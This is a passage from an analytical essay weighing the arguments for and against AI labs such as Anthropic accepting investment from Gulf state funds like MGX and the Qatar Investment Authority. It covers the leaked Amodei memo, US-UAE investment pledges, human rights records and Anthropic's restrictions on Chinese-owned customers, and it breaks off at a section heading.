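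Anthropic also had more to lose than OpenAI from falling behind. Most of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses that build its models into their own products. Those customers can quickly switch to a better model, whereas ChatGPT has users who return out of habit.

The round under discussion in July 2025 was for up to $5 billion, which didn't obviously require money from a Gulf government. The memo makes more sense as preparation for later rounds, when the amounts would be ten times larger. Anthropic could also have taken more from Amazon and Google, though Amodei might have liked that no better. Both sell Anthropic computing power, and Google competes with it directly. Adding Gulf funds to its investors makes a lab less dependent on any one of them, although this was not the reason he gave.

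His explanation of fundraising has since changed in emphasis. By June 2026, when Anthropic was growing far faster than it had planned, he described raising money as a "buffer" against uncertain future revenue that required very little dilution. A lab that raises money as insurance can turn down an investor more easily than one that would fall behind without the money. The moral case for accepting dictators' money is also weaker then, because the memo justified the harm by the need for capital.

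### Would a refusal hurt the regimes or only the lab?

Buying shares makes a government richer only by the amount the shares earn beyond what the same money would have earned elsewhere. If Anthropic turns a fund away, the fund keeps its money and can buy shares in another lab.

Qatar's 2025 investment in Anthropic was worth about 6.9 times its cost after the first day of trading. The fund could instead have put $1 billion into OpenAI's $40 billion round of 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion. Those shares would be worth around $4 billion if OpenAI's next round goes ahead at the $1.4 trillion discussed in October, allowing for the new shares it has sold since. By that rough comparison, a refusal from Anthropic would have cost Qatar nearly $3 billion for each billion invested. In 2025, though, nobody could be sure that Anthropic would grow faster than OpenAI, so a refusal would have seemed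 to cost the fund almost nothing.

Even the actual gains are small beside what these governments already own. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, Mubadala and the assets that L'imad took over from ADQ come to about $1.65 trillion, and MGX's $20 billion gain on Anthropic is about 1.2 percent of that. Abu Dhabi could already afford nearly any data center or surveillance system that someone would sell it, and that would still be true if Anthropic had refused the money.

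Refusing Gulf investment would have done little to weaken the regimes, and Amodei is right that the cost would have fallen mainly on the lab. But this doesn't answer the objection about complicity, which is that going into business with a dictatorship is wrong whether or not refusing would weaken it.

### Rivals will take the money anyway

This part of the case could justify far more than Amodei wants. G42 is building a data-center campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as a partner. If Anthropic may take Gulf money because its rivals do and its refusal would change little, the same reasoning would let it put a data center in Abu Dhabi, since the campus will exist either way and OpenAI will have the advantage of using it.

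To avoid that conclusion, Amodei needs a reason for refusing data centers that still holds when rivals build them. There are at least two. First, a data center adds to the computing power on a government's territory, and because advanced chips are scarce, one lab's abstention may leave fewer of them there. Second, a lab that hosts its models in the Gulf risks having them copied. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. OpenAI puts its own weights at risk by hosting its models there, but not Anthropic's unless Anthropic does the same. Neither reason applies to investment, because Gulf funds have plenty of money and accepting it doesn't require a lab to put its weights in the Gulf.

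Anthropic hasn't always followed its rivals. Amodei said in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that it cut off access to its models in China, at a cost of several hundred million dollars, when that was a significant fraction of its revenue. Other companies were free to serve those customers. By his account, Anthropic has sometimes accepted a large loss to keep to a limit, which is better evidence for the fifth step than any promise in the memo. It also shows that competition didn't force the decision on Gulf money. Anthropic judged that cutting off access in China was worth the financial loss but that refusing Gulf money wasn't.

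The passages on the "race to the bottom" describe a familiar collective action problem. Every lab might prefer that none of them took Gulf money, yet each does better by taking it whatever the others do. A lab can therefore consistently take the money while asking for a rule that would stop everyone. Amodei wrote that he wished Anthropic weren't in this position. But his public campaigning has been for chip controls, and Anthropic would lose more from a ban on Gulf capital now than it would have in 2025, since its Gulf shareholders would be affected.

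### Is the line between money and control stable?

The case for the distinction is that a fund buying newly issued shares loses its bargaining power over the money once it pays, because an ordinary shareholder can't demand it back. The lab can then spend the money on chips in the United States, so capital from an authoritarian state ends up as computing power in a democracy.

A country that hosts a lab's data center gains power over the lab over time, because the lab would lose more in a dispute as it serves more of its customers from there. The host government controls the site's electricity, permits and physical access, and it could seize the machines. The same reasoning explains why Amodei thought the danger of a financial stake lay in future funding rounds, the one part of an investment that the fund can still withhold.

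A ban on data centers is also easy to check, because anyone can see whether Anthropic has opened a site in Abu Dhabi. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether an investment is "purely financial", since that depends on private contracts and on what an executive feels obliged to do for a large shareholder.

Amodei permitted selling access to the models, which falls between the two. A state fund could therefore ask for early access to a new model, a discount, or engineers to help its government use Claude without crossing the line he drew. The safeguard would be the acceptable use policy, but enforcing it might mean cutting off a customer whose government owns part of Anthropic, which would be harder than cutting off one with no stake.

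Gulf investment before the AI boom supports Amodei's case. Gulf sovereign funds put large sums into Silicon Valley after the 2008 financial crisis, and Phenomenal World (2026) finds that these stakes brought little technology transfer and did little for industry in the Gulf, so they were in effect purely financial. The same article argues that Gulf states now seem to be changing their approach through their deals with the Trump administration. If they now invest partly to get chips, models and data centers, the largest investments are more likely to come with requests, as Amodei feared.

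Anthropic's different treatment of Saudi Arabia is a further difficulty. If narrow terms are enough to remove the national security risk from Emirati and Qatari money, they should also be enough for Saudi money. Anthropic may have had reasons for trusting one government more than another, but then its protection depends partly on its judgment of the investor as well as on the terms.

### After the memo

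Qatar's fund invested within two months, and MGX followed in 2026. Anthropic disclosed both investments but explained little. It named the Qatar Investment Authority as a "significant" investor, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). Its press statement after the leak, carried in Benzinga's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei not thrilled about it but admits accepting investment*, was about serving the Middle East commercially under its usage policy. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI. The paper concentrated on China and didn't mention Abu Dhabi's stake, and the company declined to comment when The Intercept asked about it. The leaked memo gives a much fuller account of Anthropic's reasons than these public statements.

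The June 2026 interviewer asked Amodei whether his biggest backers were really in charge, naming Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but no Gulf fund. Amodei answered that he had kept calling for chip export controls despite chipmakers' objections. This is some evidence that he will contradict an investor in public. It is weaker evidence that he would contradict a Gulf fund, because Nvidia earns money from the chips Anthropic uses and so has its own reason to keep the relationship going.

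Amodei wrote about authoritarian states again in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he wrote, in a passage on China quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He also considers non-democratic countries that host large data centers but have no frontier lab of their own, a description that fits the Gulf monarchies. He ranks them well below China as a danger because they can run advanced models but cannot build better ones. He sees a risk that such a government could seize the data centers and use the AI inside them for its own ends.

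That ranking agrees with the memo, and the blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged the whole essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. The essay gives the fourth step a clearer basis than the memo did because it identifies expropriation as the danger, and a minority shareholder can't expropriate anything.

The essay puts AI companies themselves in the next tier of risk, partly because they control large data centers and train the most capable models. Amodei admitted that this was awkward for a chief executive to write. The ranking also complicates his view of shareholdings. If the companies are dangerous because of what they control, then it matters who can influence them, and a state fund that owns shares and may join the next funding round has at least some chance of influencing them.

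## The case that shared ownership ties the Gulf to the United States

Amodei wanted Gulf money while keeping Gulf governments at a distance. The Trump administration, OpenAI and the Gulf investors see less reason for that distance. They think a government that owns part of American AI wants it to succeed, so its shares benefit the United States beyond the money they bring in.

Supporters have mostly made this case in press releases and speeches about a wider package of deals that includes the lab shares. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the new AI agreement a milestone toward "U.S. AI dominance", according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a data-center project in Abu Dhabi under a program "rooted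 in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships", although the UAE is a monarchy. That October, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East", according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). Sacks was defending chip sales, but supporters of Gulf investment can similarly argue that money American labs refuse might go to China.

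Elon Musk's xAI has sold shares to Gulf state funds. It also joined MGX's data-center partnership with BlackRock and Microsoft in March 2025, according to a White House statement archived by the American Presidency Project.

The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, has gone furthest in describing the investments as a commitment to one side. "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away," he said on May 9, 2026, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

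### Three claims

Ownership is supposed to give the investor a reason not to harm the company or its home country. If Abu Dhabi did something that badly damaged Anthropic, such as leaking its technology to a Chinese competitor, it would destroy its own wealth, including MGX's gain of about $20 billion. Washington can also freeze a foreign government's American assets, as it did with Russian central bank reserves in 2022, so a government that owns such assets has much more to lose than one that owns none.

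Gulf money is also supposed to build American data centers that would otherwise be delayed. In July 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on America's AI Action Plan* described Emirati investment as "strengthening American energy and compute infrastructure". Hancock reports that Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called the Gulf "an external accelerator" for AI spending. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes Brett McGurk, who coordinated Middle East policy in the Biden White House, as saying he didn't know "how you win the AI race without partners who have massive capital". McGurk now advises Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE, so he has a commercial interest in such partnerships.

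Finally, supporters describe the funds as ordinary investors that need income after oil and don't interfere in the companies they invest in. MGX attributed its 2025 investment in OpenAI to its "conviction in the company's accelerating product momentum and revenue growth", according to Khan. As an example of the funds' record, the embassy cites GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker that Mubadala has backed for more than 15 years. The company has factories in New York and Vermont and makes classified chips for American defense.

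GlobalFoundries is good evidence for this case because Mubadala owned the whole company until it went public in 2021, which gave it far more power than any Gulf fund has over a lab. But the American government closely supervised the company's defense work, which may partly explain Mubadala's good behavior there. The temptation to misuse a stake is also greater with a lab, because its models would be directly useful to an investor's own security service, whereas a chip factory makes other companies' designs.

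The claim that ownership binds Abu Dhabi to the United States is hard to reconcile with the claim that its funds only want returns, because an investor that only wants returns will sell when it finds something better. Al Otaiba's promise not to diversify away is the kind a government makes to an ally, and a fund manager with a duty to investors would be unwise to make it. Supporters can correctly reply that the two motives agree for now, since American labs have been among the best investments available. But this leaves the tie weakest after a fall in the value of American AI, when it would matter most.

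### The matching promise of May 2025

The US-UAE arrangement of May 2025 is meant to ensure that Emirati money goes into American data centers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) has the clearest public wording, which commits the UAE to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". The Commerce Department's announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus said that G42 would also invest in the United States, but it included no matching requirement.

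Press accounts disagree about what the UAE will match in dollars. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that for every dollar the UAE puts into the Abu Dhabi campus, it will put another into American AI infrastructure, including OpenAI's Stargate venture. Five months later, a Bloomberg report in The Star said the UAE would match the value of the chips it receives.

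These versions could produce very different sums. If a one-gigawatt data center in Texas costs $10 billion and an Emirati fund pays $1 billion of it, the UAE could count only its $1 billion under either dollar version. Under the White House wording, it could arguably count the whole gigawatt, because it helped finance a site of that size. An unnamed source told Axios that the total would be about $20 billion, with $8 billion to $10 billion each for the Gulf and the United States, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Announces First Stargate Global Project in UAE*.

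Officials at a June 2026 meeting said that the UAE and its partners had committed to build 5.7 gigawatts of new computing capacity in the United States, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE ‘ahead of schedule’ to invest $1.4 trillion in US* (2026). On paper, that exceeds the 5 gigawatts planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. But the American figure includes whatever the partners are paying for, and it counts commitments rather than working data centers.

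The dollar match is harder to check. When Washington approved the first chip exports in October 2025, a US official told Bloomberg that the UAE had made concrete plans for a reciprocal amount of investment, but wouldn't give a figure for either the exports or the investment.

Even if the promised investment arrives, the data centers might have been built just as soon without it. MGX's largest American data-center deal was for Aligned, an existing company, so most of the $40 billion price went to the previous owners. The $5 billion that the new owners have since committed to expansion is a better measure of what the deal added. Mubadala's investment arm also co-led a $1.375 billion funding round for Crusoe, an American data-center start-up, and that money could pay for construction directly. How much either sum speeds up construction depends on whether builders are short of money. If they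 are waiting for electricity or chips, a new investor mostly replaces another one.

### How much of the pledges is new money?

The data-center promise is part of much larger pledges. The White House lists $1.4 trillion from the UAE over ten years, $600 billion from Saudi Arabia and $1.2 trillion from Qatar.

| Country | Pledge | What can be traced by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | $1.4 trillion | More than $100 billion of announced deals in the first year, including purchases; no itemized total |
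| Saudi Arabia | $600 billion | In the labs, HUMAIN's $3 billion in xAI, or 0.5 percent of the pledge |
| Qatar | $1.2 trillion | In the labs, stakes in Anthropic and xAI of unpublished size |

The Qatari total is about twice the assets the Qatar Investment Authority manages, so it must include purchases, other parties' money or wealth that Qatar doesn't have yet. The UAE's pledge comes to $140 billion a year, about 14 times what MGX plans to spend annually in total.

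The UAE's progress is the best documented, mostly by organizations that want the partnership to succeed. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* (2026) counted more than $100 billion in "investments, purchases, and deals" in the year after Trump's visit. Khaleej Times overstated this by reporting that the UAE had "invested" the money. The council's list of key deals includes $65.5 billion of Boeing aircraft orders from three Emirati airlines. It also includes a $60 billion partnership in which ExxonMobil and two other American companies expand oil and gas production in the UAE, so some of the money is going from the United States to the UAE. Those items and the $40 billion Aligned purchase add up to about $165 billion, so the council's headline figure can't be the sum of its list.

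Aircraft orders may well count toward the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge, which Semafor's *UAE delivers on US investment pledge* (2026) describes as a framework for "investments and procurement". But buying an airliner gives a government no continuing stake in American success, so procurement does little to support the argument that shared ownership ties the Gulf to the United States.

Emirati officials say they are ahead of their commitments to the United States. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, met Lutnick in Washington in June 2026 and announced that "we are exceeding commitments we made to the US one year ago", according to UAE Preferred's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). The two men reviewed a progress report, but the announcement gave neither the targets nor the total. In a letter of October 19, 2026, Al Otaiba put Emirati spending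 and investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead of First-Year Targets* (2026) pointed out that the figures in the letter didn't show how he reached that total.

Holland and Maccioni reported for Reuters in March 2025 that some of the UAE's $1.4 trillion US investment pledge was already public when the White House announced it, but that an aluminum smelter was new (*UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says*). The smelter is a $4 billion project in Oklahoma, about 0.3 percent of the total.

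A further difficulty is that the UAE already had a great deal of money in the United States. Al Otaiba said in May 2026 that it had "a trillion dollars already invested", and the UAE was still using that figure in November (Fitzgerald, 2026, *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum*). But the White House put Emirati direct investment at $35 billion in 2023. Both figures could be right, because direct investment normally means stakes of at least 10 percent, and so excludes bonds and small shareholdings such as MGX's stake in Anthropic.

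Even if the trillion-dollar pledge is real, a fund could invest toward it by selling $10 billion of American bonds and putting the proceeds into an American data center, which would bring no new money into the country. This might still be useful, since the administration wants data centers built. Abu Dhabi would be no more exposed to the United States than before, though its money would be harder to withdraw quickly. The public figures don't separate moves like this from new capital.

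### Does the dependence run both ways?

Washington has more power over the Gulf's money than the Gulf has over American AI. MGX could sell its shares, but after the heavy demand in Anthropic's listing, other buyers would probably take its place at some price. The United States can freeze the shares and withhold things Abu Dhabi badly wants, such as advanced chips. G42 will lose its current access to those chips in April 2027 unless it gets renewed approval or becomes an American company, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). G42 has reportedly held exploratory talks about selling a majority interest to an American company. Such a sale would give the United States control of Abu Dhabi's main AI company, while Abu Dhabi would still have only small minority stakes in the American labs.

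But Washington has to be willing to use this power. EnterpriseAM argues that the Emirati stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give the administration "a big incentive" to keep the chips flowing, because AI is largely holding up the American stock market. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, which also have influence in Washington, own part of G42. The United States also relies on military bases in the UAE, which have become more important since the war with Iran began. The ties that make the investor careful could therefore also make the American government slow to enforce its own rules, though supporters of Gulf investment tend to mention only the investor's caution.

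Shared ownership also discourages only conduct that lowers the value of the shares. If the UAE's security service used an American model to watch dissidents, or a fund passed on what it had learned about an unreleased product, the lab's share price might not move unless someone found out. As a shareholder, Abu Dhabi would then have an interest in keeping the conduct secret. The argument for shared ownership as a deterrent is strongest for open sabotage, which few people expect from a state fund.

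Large foreign holdings don't always prevent open conflict. Russia held hundreds of billions of dollars in Western financial systems when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and it lost access to them. The UAE is an American partner with little reason for such a break, so the comparison is limited, but it shows that a government can decide that something else matters more than its foreign assets.

### What MGX's stakes in three rivals suggest

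A sensible financial investor that expected AI to be valuable but couldn't tell which lab would win would own part of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A government that wanted to steer a lab would do better to concentrate its money in one. Other investors also spread their money, including Miami-based Alpha Wave Global, which has backed all three, counting SpaceX as the owner of xAI, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s money man pledges accelerated US investment* (2026). Alpha Wave is a less independent example than it used to be, because a company that Sheikh Tahnoon controls has bought a majority of it.

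A government that wants good relations with whichever lab ends up ahead would also buy stakes in all of them. The spread of stakes fits both motives equally well, so telling the motives apart requires other evidence.

That evidence points to mixed motives. Abu Dhabi could have bought technology shares through the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority or Mubadala, but after the release of ChatGPT it decided it needed a dedicated vehicle, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The UAE wants AI to contribute 40 percent of its economic output by 2031, and Saudi Arabia wants 12 percent by the end of the decade. Dividends from American companies would not meet either target. Both countries need the technology at home, and a stake in a lab may help them get it. MGX also took 15 percent of TikTok's new American business, a deal for which the Trump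 administration needed buyers.

David Scott, MGX's chief strategy and safety officer, made an argument about American strategy at the June 2026 meeting, saying that the way to win the AI race is "by having your technology diffused deeply around the world". That argument also favors putting more American AI in the Gulf. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's state oil company and G42 announced a multi-year partnership with OpenAI on November 2, 2026, and that Abu Dhabi investment firms made agreements with OpenAI on financial analysis and AI in public administration. An oil company might buy this software from anyone, and nothing shows that the shares secured the contracts, but by then Abu Dhabi was OpenAI's shareholder, customer and data-center host.

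The funds' mixed motives don't defeat the case for welcoming their money, because an investor who wants profit, technology and American friendship has more reasons to protect the relationship than one who wants profit alone. But those motives do undercut the reassurance that the funds are ordinary shareholders with nothing to ask for. MGX's holdings also tie it to the industry more than to any single lab. If a decision by Abu Dhabi hurt Anthropic and sent its customers to OpenAI, MGX would recover part of its loss through its OpenAI shares.

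## The case for refusing Gulf state money

Opponents of Gulf investment object first to how these governments treat their own people, which supporters seldom mention. They argue that a lab shouldn't enrich a government that jails and spies on its critics, even if that government is a reliable US ally and never asks the lab for a favor.

The Intercept, an American investigative news site, made the case most directly in June 2026. It contrasted MGX's purchases of Anthropic shares in February and May with Anthropic's statement in a May policy paper that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". It quoted Matthew Tokson, a University of Utah law professor who studies AI and security. Tokson generally agrees with Anthropic about restricting chip exports to China, but he said the Emirati stake suggested that the company's arguments against authoritarianism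 were "more based on a cynical policy position than a sincere passion for democracy". Anthropic declined to comment, and MGX didn't respond. Tangermann had made a similar criticism when the 2025 memo leaked, pointing out that Anthropic's written principles for Claude draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Neither The Intercept nor Tokson proposed a rule for what labs should do. Human rights groups supply much of the evidence, but their country reports cover the governments, not AI shareholdings. So the full case for refusal has to be pieced together. It contains four arguments that people often treat as one: the lab shares in the government's wrongdoing, improves the ruler's reputation by association, becomes less willing to criticize him, and contradicts its own principles.

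### How the three governments treat their critics

Freedom House, an American organization that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, rates the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Saudi Arabia "Not Free" in its 2026 survey (*United Arab Emirates*, 2026; *Qatar*, 2026; *Saudi Arabia*).

| Country | Overall score (of 100) | Political rights (of 40) | Civil liberties (of 60) | Internet freedom (of 100) |
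|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 25 | 7 | 18 | Not given |
| UAE | 18 | 5 | 13 | 28 |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | 1 | 8 | 25 |

For comparison, Freedom House gave the United States 81, three points lower than the year before. None of the Gulf scores changed. The Intercept describes Freedom House as backed by the State Department, but the organization says only nongovernmental sources fund this survey.

In March 2025 the UAE's Supreme Court upheld 15-year sentences against five human rights defenders for their online writing, according to Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* page on internet freedom. One of them, the blogger Ahmed Mansoor, had been in custody since 2017, and his jailers had reportedly tortured him. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026) reports that the court upheld the convictions of 53 defenders and dissidents in the same mass trial. The government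 also pursues critics abroad. In January 2025 Lebanon extradited the poet Abdulrahman al-Qaradawi to the UAE, reportedly over a video in which he criticized the Egyptian, Emirati and Saudi governments. He was still missing when Freedom House's review period ended.

Saudi Arabia executed at least 356 people in 2025, a record for the second year running and more than twice the 170 executed in 2023. Freedom House credits it with some reforms, such as freeing dozens of people jailed for social media posts or activism. Qatar has the best Freedom House score of the three states, though its emir holds all executive and legislative power and ultimately controls the courts. Anthropic has roughly followed this ranking, refusing Saudi buyers in 2024 and later taking Qatari and Emirati money.

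In its *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*, the US State Department lists credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and repression of people abroad by the UAE, and finds that the government took no credible steps to punish the officials responsible. The department's summary for Saudi Arabia, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, also lists unlawful killings and torture.

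People disagree about how far to trust that edition. Arab Center Washington DC's *Trump Administration Guts State’s Human Rights Reports* objected that the administration had removed coverage of important violations in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Washington Examiner's *State Department releases first human rights report after reshuffling* reported that Qatar largely escaped the scrutiny of earlier years. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary still judged the reports "generally honest" about American allies. The gaps may reflect American diplomacy more than conditions in the Gulf. The remaining findings are hard to dismiss as the work of hostile activists, because the administration that published them was signing large deals with the same governments.

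### G42, Sheikh Tahnoon and ToTok

The allegations against G42 and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, mostly concern surveillance that predates MGX. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was covertly watching people through the messaging app ToTok. The next year Bill Marczak, a senior researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, linked the app to Sheikh Tahnoon through G42 and placed the sheikh at the center of numerous hacking and espionage operations. A 2025 Wired profile quoted a former G42 engineer as saying that AI had analyzed every ToTok voice, video and text chat for anything the government considered suspicious.

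The Intercept, which summarizes all three accounts, also reports that journalists and scholars have tied Sheikh Tahnoon to campaigns to hack the phones of Emirati dissidents and human rights advocates. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept, and neither G42 nor MGX answered its requests to interview Sheikh Tahnoon.

The claim that AI read all the chats has only one source, an unnamed engineer. The link between ToTok and the Emirati state is better supported, because a newspaper, an academic researcher and a magazine all reported it, though none of these reports is a court finding. American authorities acted in a related case, in which three former US intelligence employees paid fines for giving the UAE government hacking software that targeted perceived opponents, according to an earlier edition of Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* internet page. That case is evidence about the UAE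 government but not about G42.

Critics care about this record because one man chairs both the company accused of surveillance and the company that owns part of the labs, although nothing in the record involves an American lab's model.

### Do the profits pay for repression?

The complicity argument is weakest when taken literally, as the claim that a lab's success pays for repression. Imprisoning a blogger costs a rich state almost nothing, and MGX's gain on Anthropic is small beside Abu Dhabi's other wealth. The gain is also on paper, so Abu Dhabi can't spend it without selling the shares or borrowing against them.

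Human Rights Watch also covers evidence of Emirati support for the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war. The UAE denies providing support. Extra wealth could matter more in wars because they cost more, though a government with the UAE's reserves could probably find the money anyway.

A better version of the argument is that knowingly going into business with a torturer is wrong even if the torturer would have been just as rich otherwise. If Abu Dhabi owns 1.4 percent of Anthropic, its rulers become $1.4 billion richer each time the company's value rises by $100 billion. Some of that may go to G42, if it still owns part of MGX.

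The best reply to the case for refusing is that refusal only leaves the profits to other labs. That is a good reply to the literal argument but not to the moral one, because the same excuse could be used to defend any partnership that someone else was willing to enter.

But the moral version needs a limit. Gulf funds own shares in many listed companies, and few people would call the staff of all of them complicit. The difference must be that Anthropic chose these investors and negotiated with them, whereas a listed company doesn't choose who buys its shares on the stock exchange. So the complaint applies most strongly to the private rounds of 2025 and 2026 and to any priority MGX received in the listing, and much less to shares that MGX might buy on the market from now on. OpenAI is still private and chooses its investors.

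### A respectable shareholding

Human Rights Watch describes a long-term Emirati strategy to improve the country's reputation, partly by hosting popular international events. Freedom House reports that Dubai's tourism authority began a program in April 2025 to pay social media influencers, which rights groups called propaganda. A stake in an admired company could serve the same purpose, especially a stake in Anthropic, which is known for caution about AI. The National (2026) reported that after the May 2026 round, MGX posted that it was excited to go on supporting Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". (Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally.) MGX, whose chairman is accused of mass surveillance, could use its stake to present itself as a supporter of AI safety.

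On the other hand, owning shares in a lab does little to advertise the investor. Most people who use Claude probably don't know who owns Anthropic, and the company seldom mentions Abu Dhabi. The stake has also brought unwelcome attention. The Intercept retold the ToTok story in 2026 because MGX had bought into Anthropic.

If the shares do improve Abu Dhabi's standing, they probably do so more among officials and executives than among the public. An American official who is wary of exporting chips to G42, or a university deciding whether to work with it, might be reassured that even Anthropic, which once refused the region's money, now accepts it. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that such reassurance has changed a decision. A lab could also keep the money and reduce the benefit to its investor by speaking frankly about the investor's record.

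### Will a lab criticize its own shareholder?

Critics expect a lab to be less willing to criticize or refuse an owner, even if the owner never threatens it. For example, an Anthropic researcher might draft a paper on governments that use AI against dissidents and include the UAE. An executive who is about to meet MGX's managers might ask whether that example is necessary, and the published version might mention only China and Russia. MGX would never have seen the draft, and readers would have no way of knowing that the UAE had been removed.

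The memo conceded that investors might gain "soft power" of this kind, but there is little public evidence that they have. Anthropic has said little publicly about its Emirati shareholder, but there are other possible explanations for this. Its public warnings were already mostly about China before any Gulf fund joined one of its rounds. China also has strong AI developers, and criticizing an American ally would have annoyed an administration already at odds with Anthropic over its dispute with the Pentagon. A better test would be whether Anthropic publicly cut off an Emirati agency that broke its usage rules. Nobody has reported such a case, or one in which Anthropic ignored a violation.

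An executive may avoid embarrassing a well-connected investor, however small its stake. Defenders' argument that small stakes give little influence is a good one about voting power, but it is less convincing about this kind of deference.

The reply also creates a difficulty for its defenders. If MGX's investment was too small to matter, Anthropic could have refused it with little loss. Even at $900 million, near the top of the range that Bloomberg Law reported, MGX's part of the February 2026 round would have been only 3 percent. If Anthropic couldn't have replaced the money, MGX had something to bargain with. Defenders can answer that no single fund matters much but that excluding every Gulf fund would leave fewer bidders and a lower share price. This is reasonable, but a somewhat lower share price is a much smaller loss than the loss of a place at the frontier feared in the memo.

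### Anthropic's rule on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic already has a rule about authoritarian ownership, but it applies to customers. The company announced it in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) in September 2025, the month Qatar's fund invested. Anthropic already refused to sell in China and some other places, but Chinese companies were getting around this through subsidiaries abroad. The new terms bar any organization whose "ownership structures subject them to control from jurisdictions where our products are not permitted", wherever it operates. That includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those places. For example, a Singapore firm that is 60 percent owned by a Shanghai company can't use Claude, but one that is 40 percent owned can, unless the Shanghai company controls it in some other way.

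The rule also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Decoder. An Anthropic executive estimated the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

Anthropic explained that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that managers find this hard to resist whatever they personally want. If the same reasoning is extended to shareholders, it applies more strongly to MGX than to most Chinese companies. A private firm in Shanghai might one day receive an order from a security service, but MGX's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and could direct the company's cooperation without one.

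What a similar rule for shareholders would exclude depends on which part of the original it copied.

| Rule for shareholders | Investors it would exclude | Effect on Gulf money |
|---|---|---|
| No investor under the control of a country where Anthropic won't sell | Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean funds | None, because Anthropic sells in the Gulf |
| No investor under the control of an authoritarian government | MGX, Mubadala, QIA, HUMAIN and the Oman Investment Authority | Ends nearly all of it |
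| No authoritarian government may own more than half of the lab | Nobody at present | None |

The second version would also apply to firms outside the Gulf if it counted indirect ownership, as the customer rule does. It might exclude Miami-based Alpha Wave because of Sheikh Tahnoon's majority stake.

Anthropic's best defense is that a customer gets to use its model, while a passive shareholder only provides money and later receives some back. A customer can use the model for military or intelligence work, or train a competing model on its answers, and Anthropic gave both dangers as reasons for barring Chinese-owned customers. On this defense, barring them while selling shares to MGX is no more contradictory than an arms maker refusing to sell missiles to a country whose citizens own some of its stock.

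That defends the two decisions better than it defends the language around them. Anthropic presented the rule as part of its commitment to "ensuring that transformative AI capabilities advance democratic interests", and it described the danger as authoritarian control. Yet the affected countries The Decoder lists are states that Washington treats as adversaries. Emirati investment is easier to reconcile with a rule against America's adversaries than with a principle that democracies must lead, and Amodei's talks with MGX, reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025), came only about a month after the rule. The stated reasoning would also seem to bar G42 as a customer, although The Intercept found signs that G42 staff can use Claude.

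Anthropic could answer that China is worse. Tokson disputes this on surveillance, saying that the UAE, like China, "is at the forefront of AI-based authoritarian surveillance". Freedom House's internet freedom scores partly support both views. China scored 9 out of 100 in the 2026 edition, according to bianet's *Türkiye internet özgürlüğünde Avrupa’nın son sırasında* (2026), compared with 28 for the UAE in the previous edition. But the UAE got zero out of six on whether state surveillance of the internet infringes privacy. A company could reasonably fear China more, and treat the two governments differently, because China is far larger and builds advanced models of its own, but the UAE would still not be a democracy.

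Consistency is also a limited reason to refuse the money, because Anthropic could become consistent by changing what it says. According to Wired's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, its spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, gave a narrower principle when the memo leaked, that the supply chain for frontier models should be "on American soil". Selling shares to Abu Dhabi doesn't violate that principle. The argument also has little force against a lab that never claimed to be defending democracy, and it would be odd if such a lab were therefore freer to take the money. The charge of hypocrisy shows that Anthropic has to change either its statements or its shareholders, and the case for changing the shareholders rests on the other three arguments.

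### Refusing only some of it

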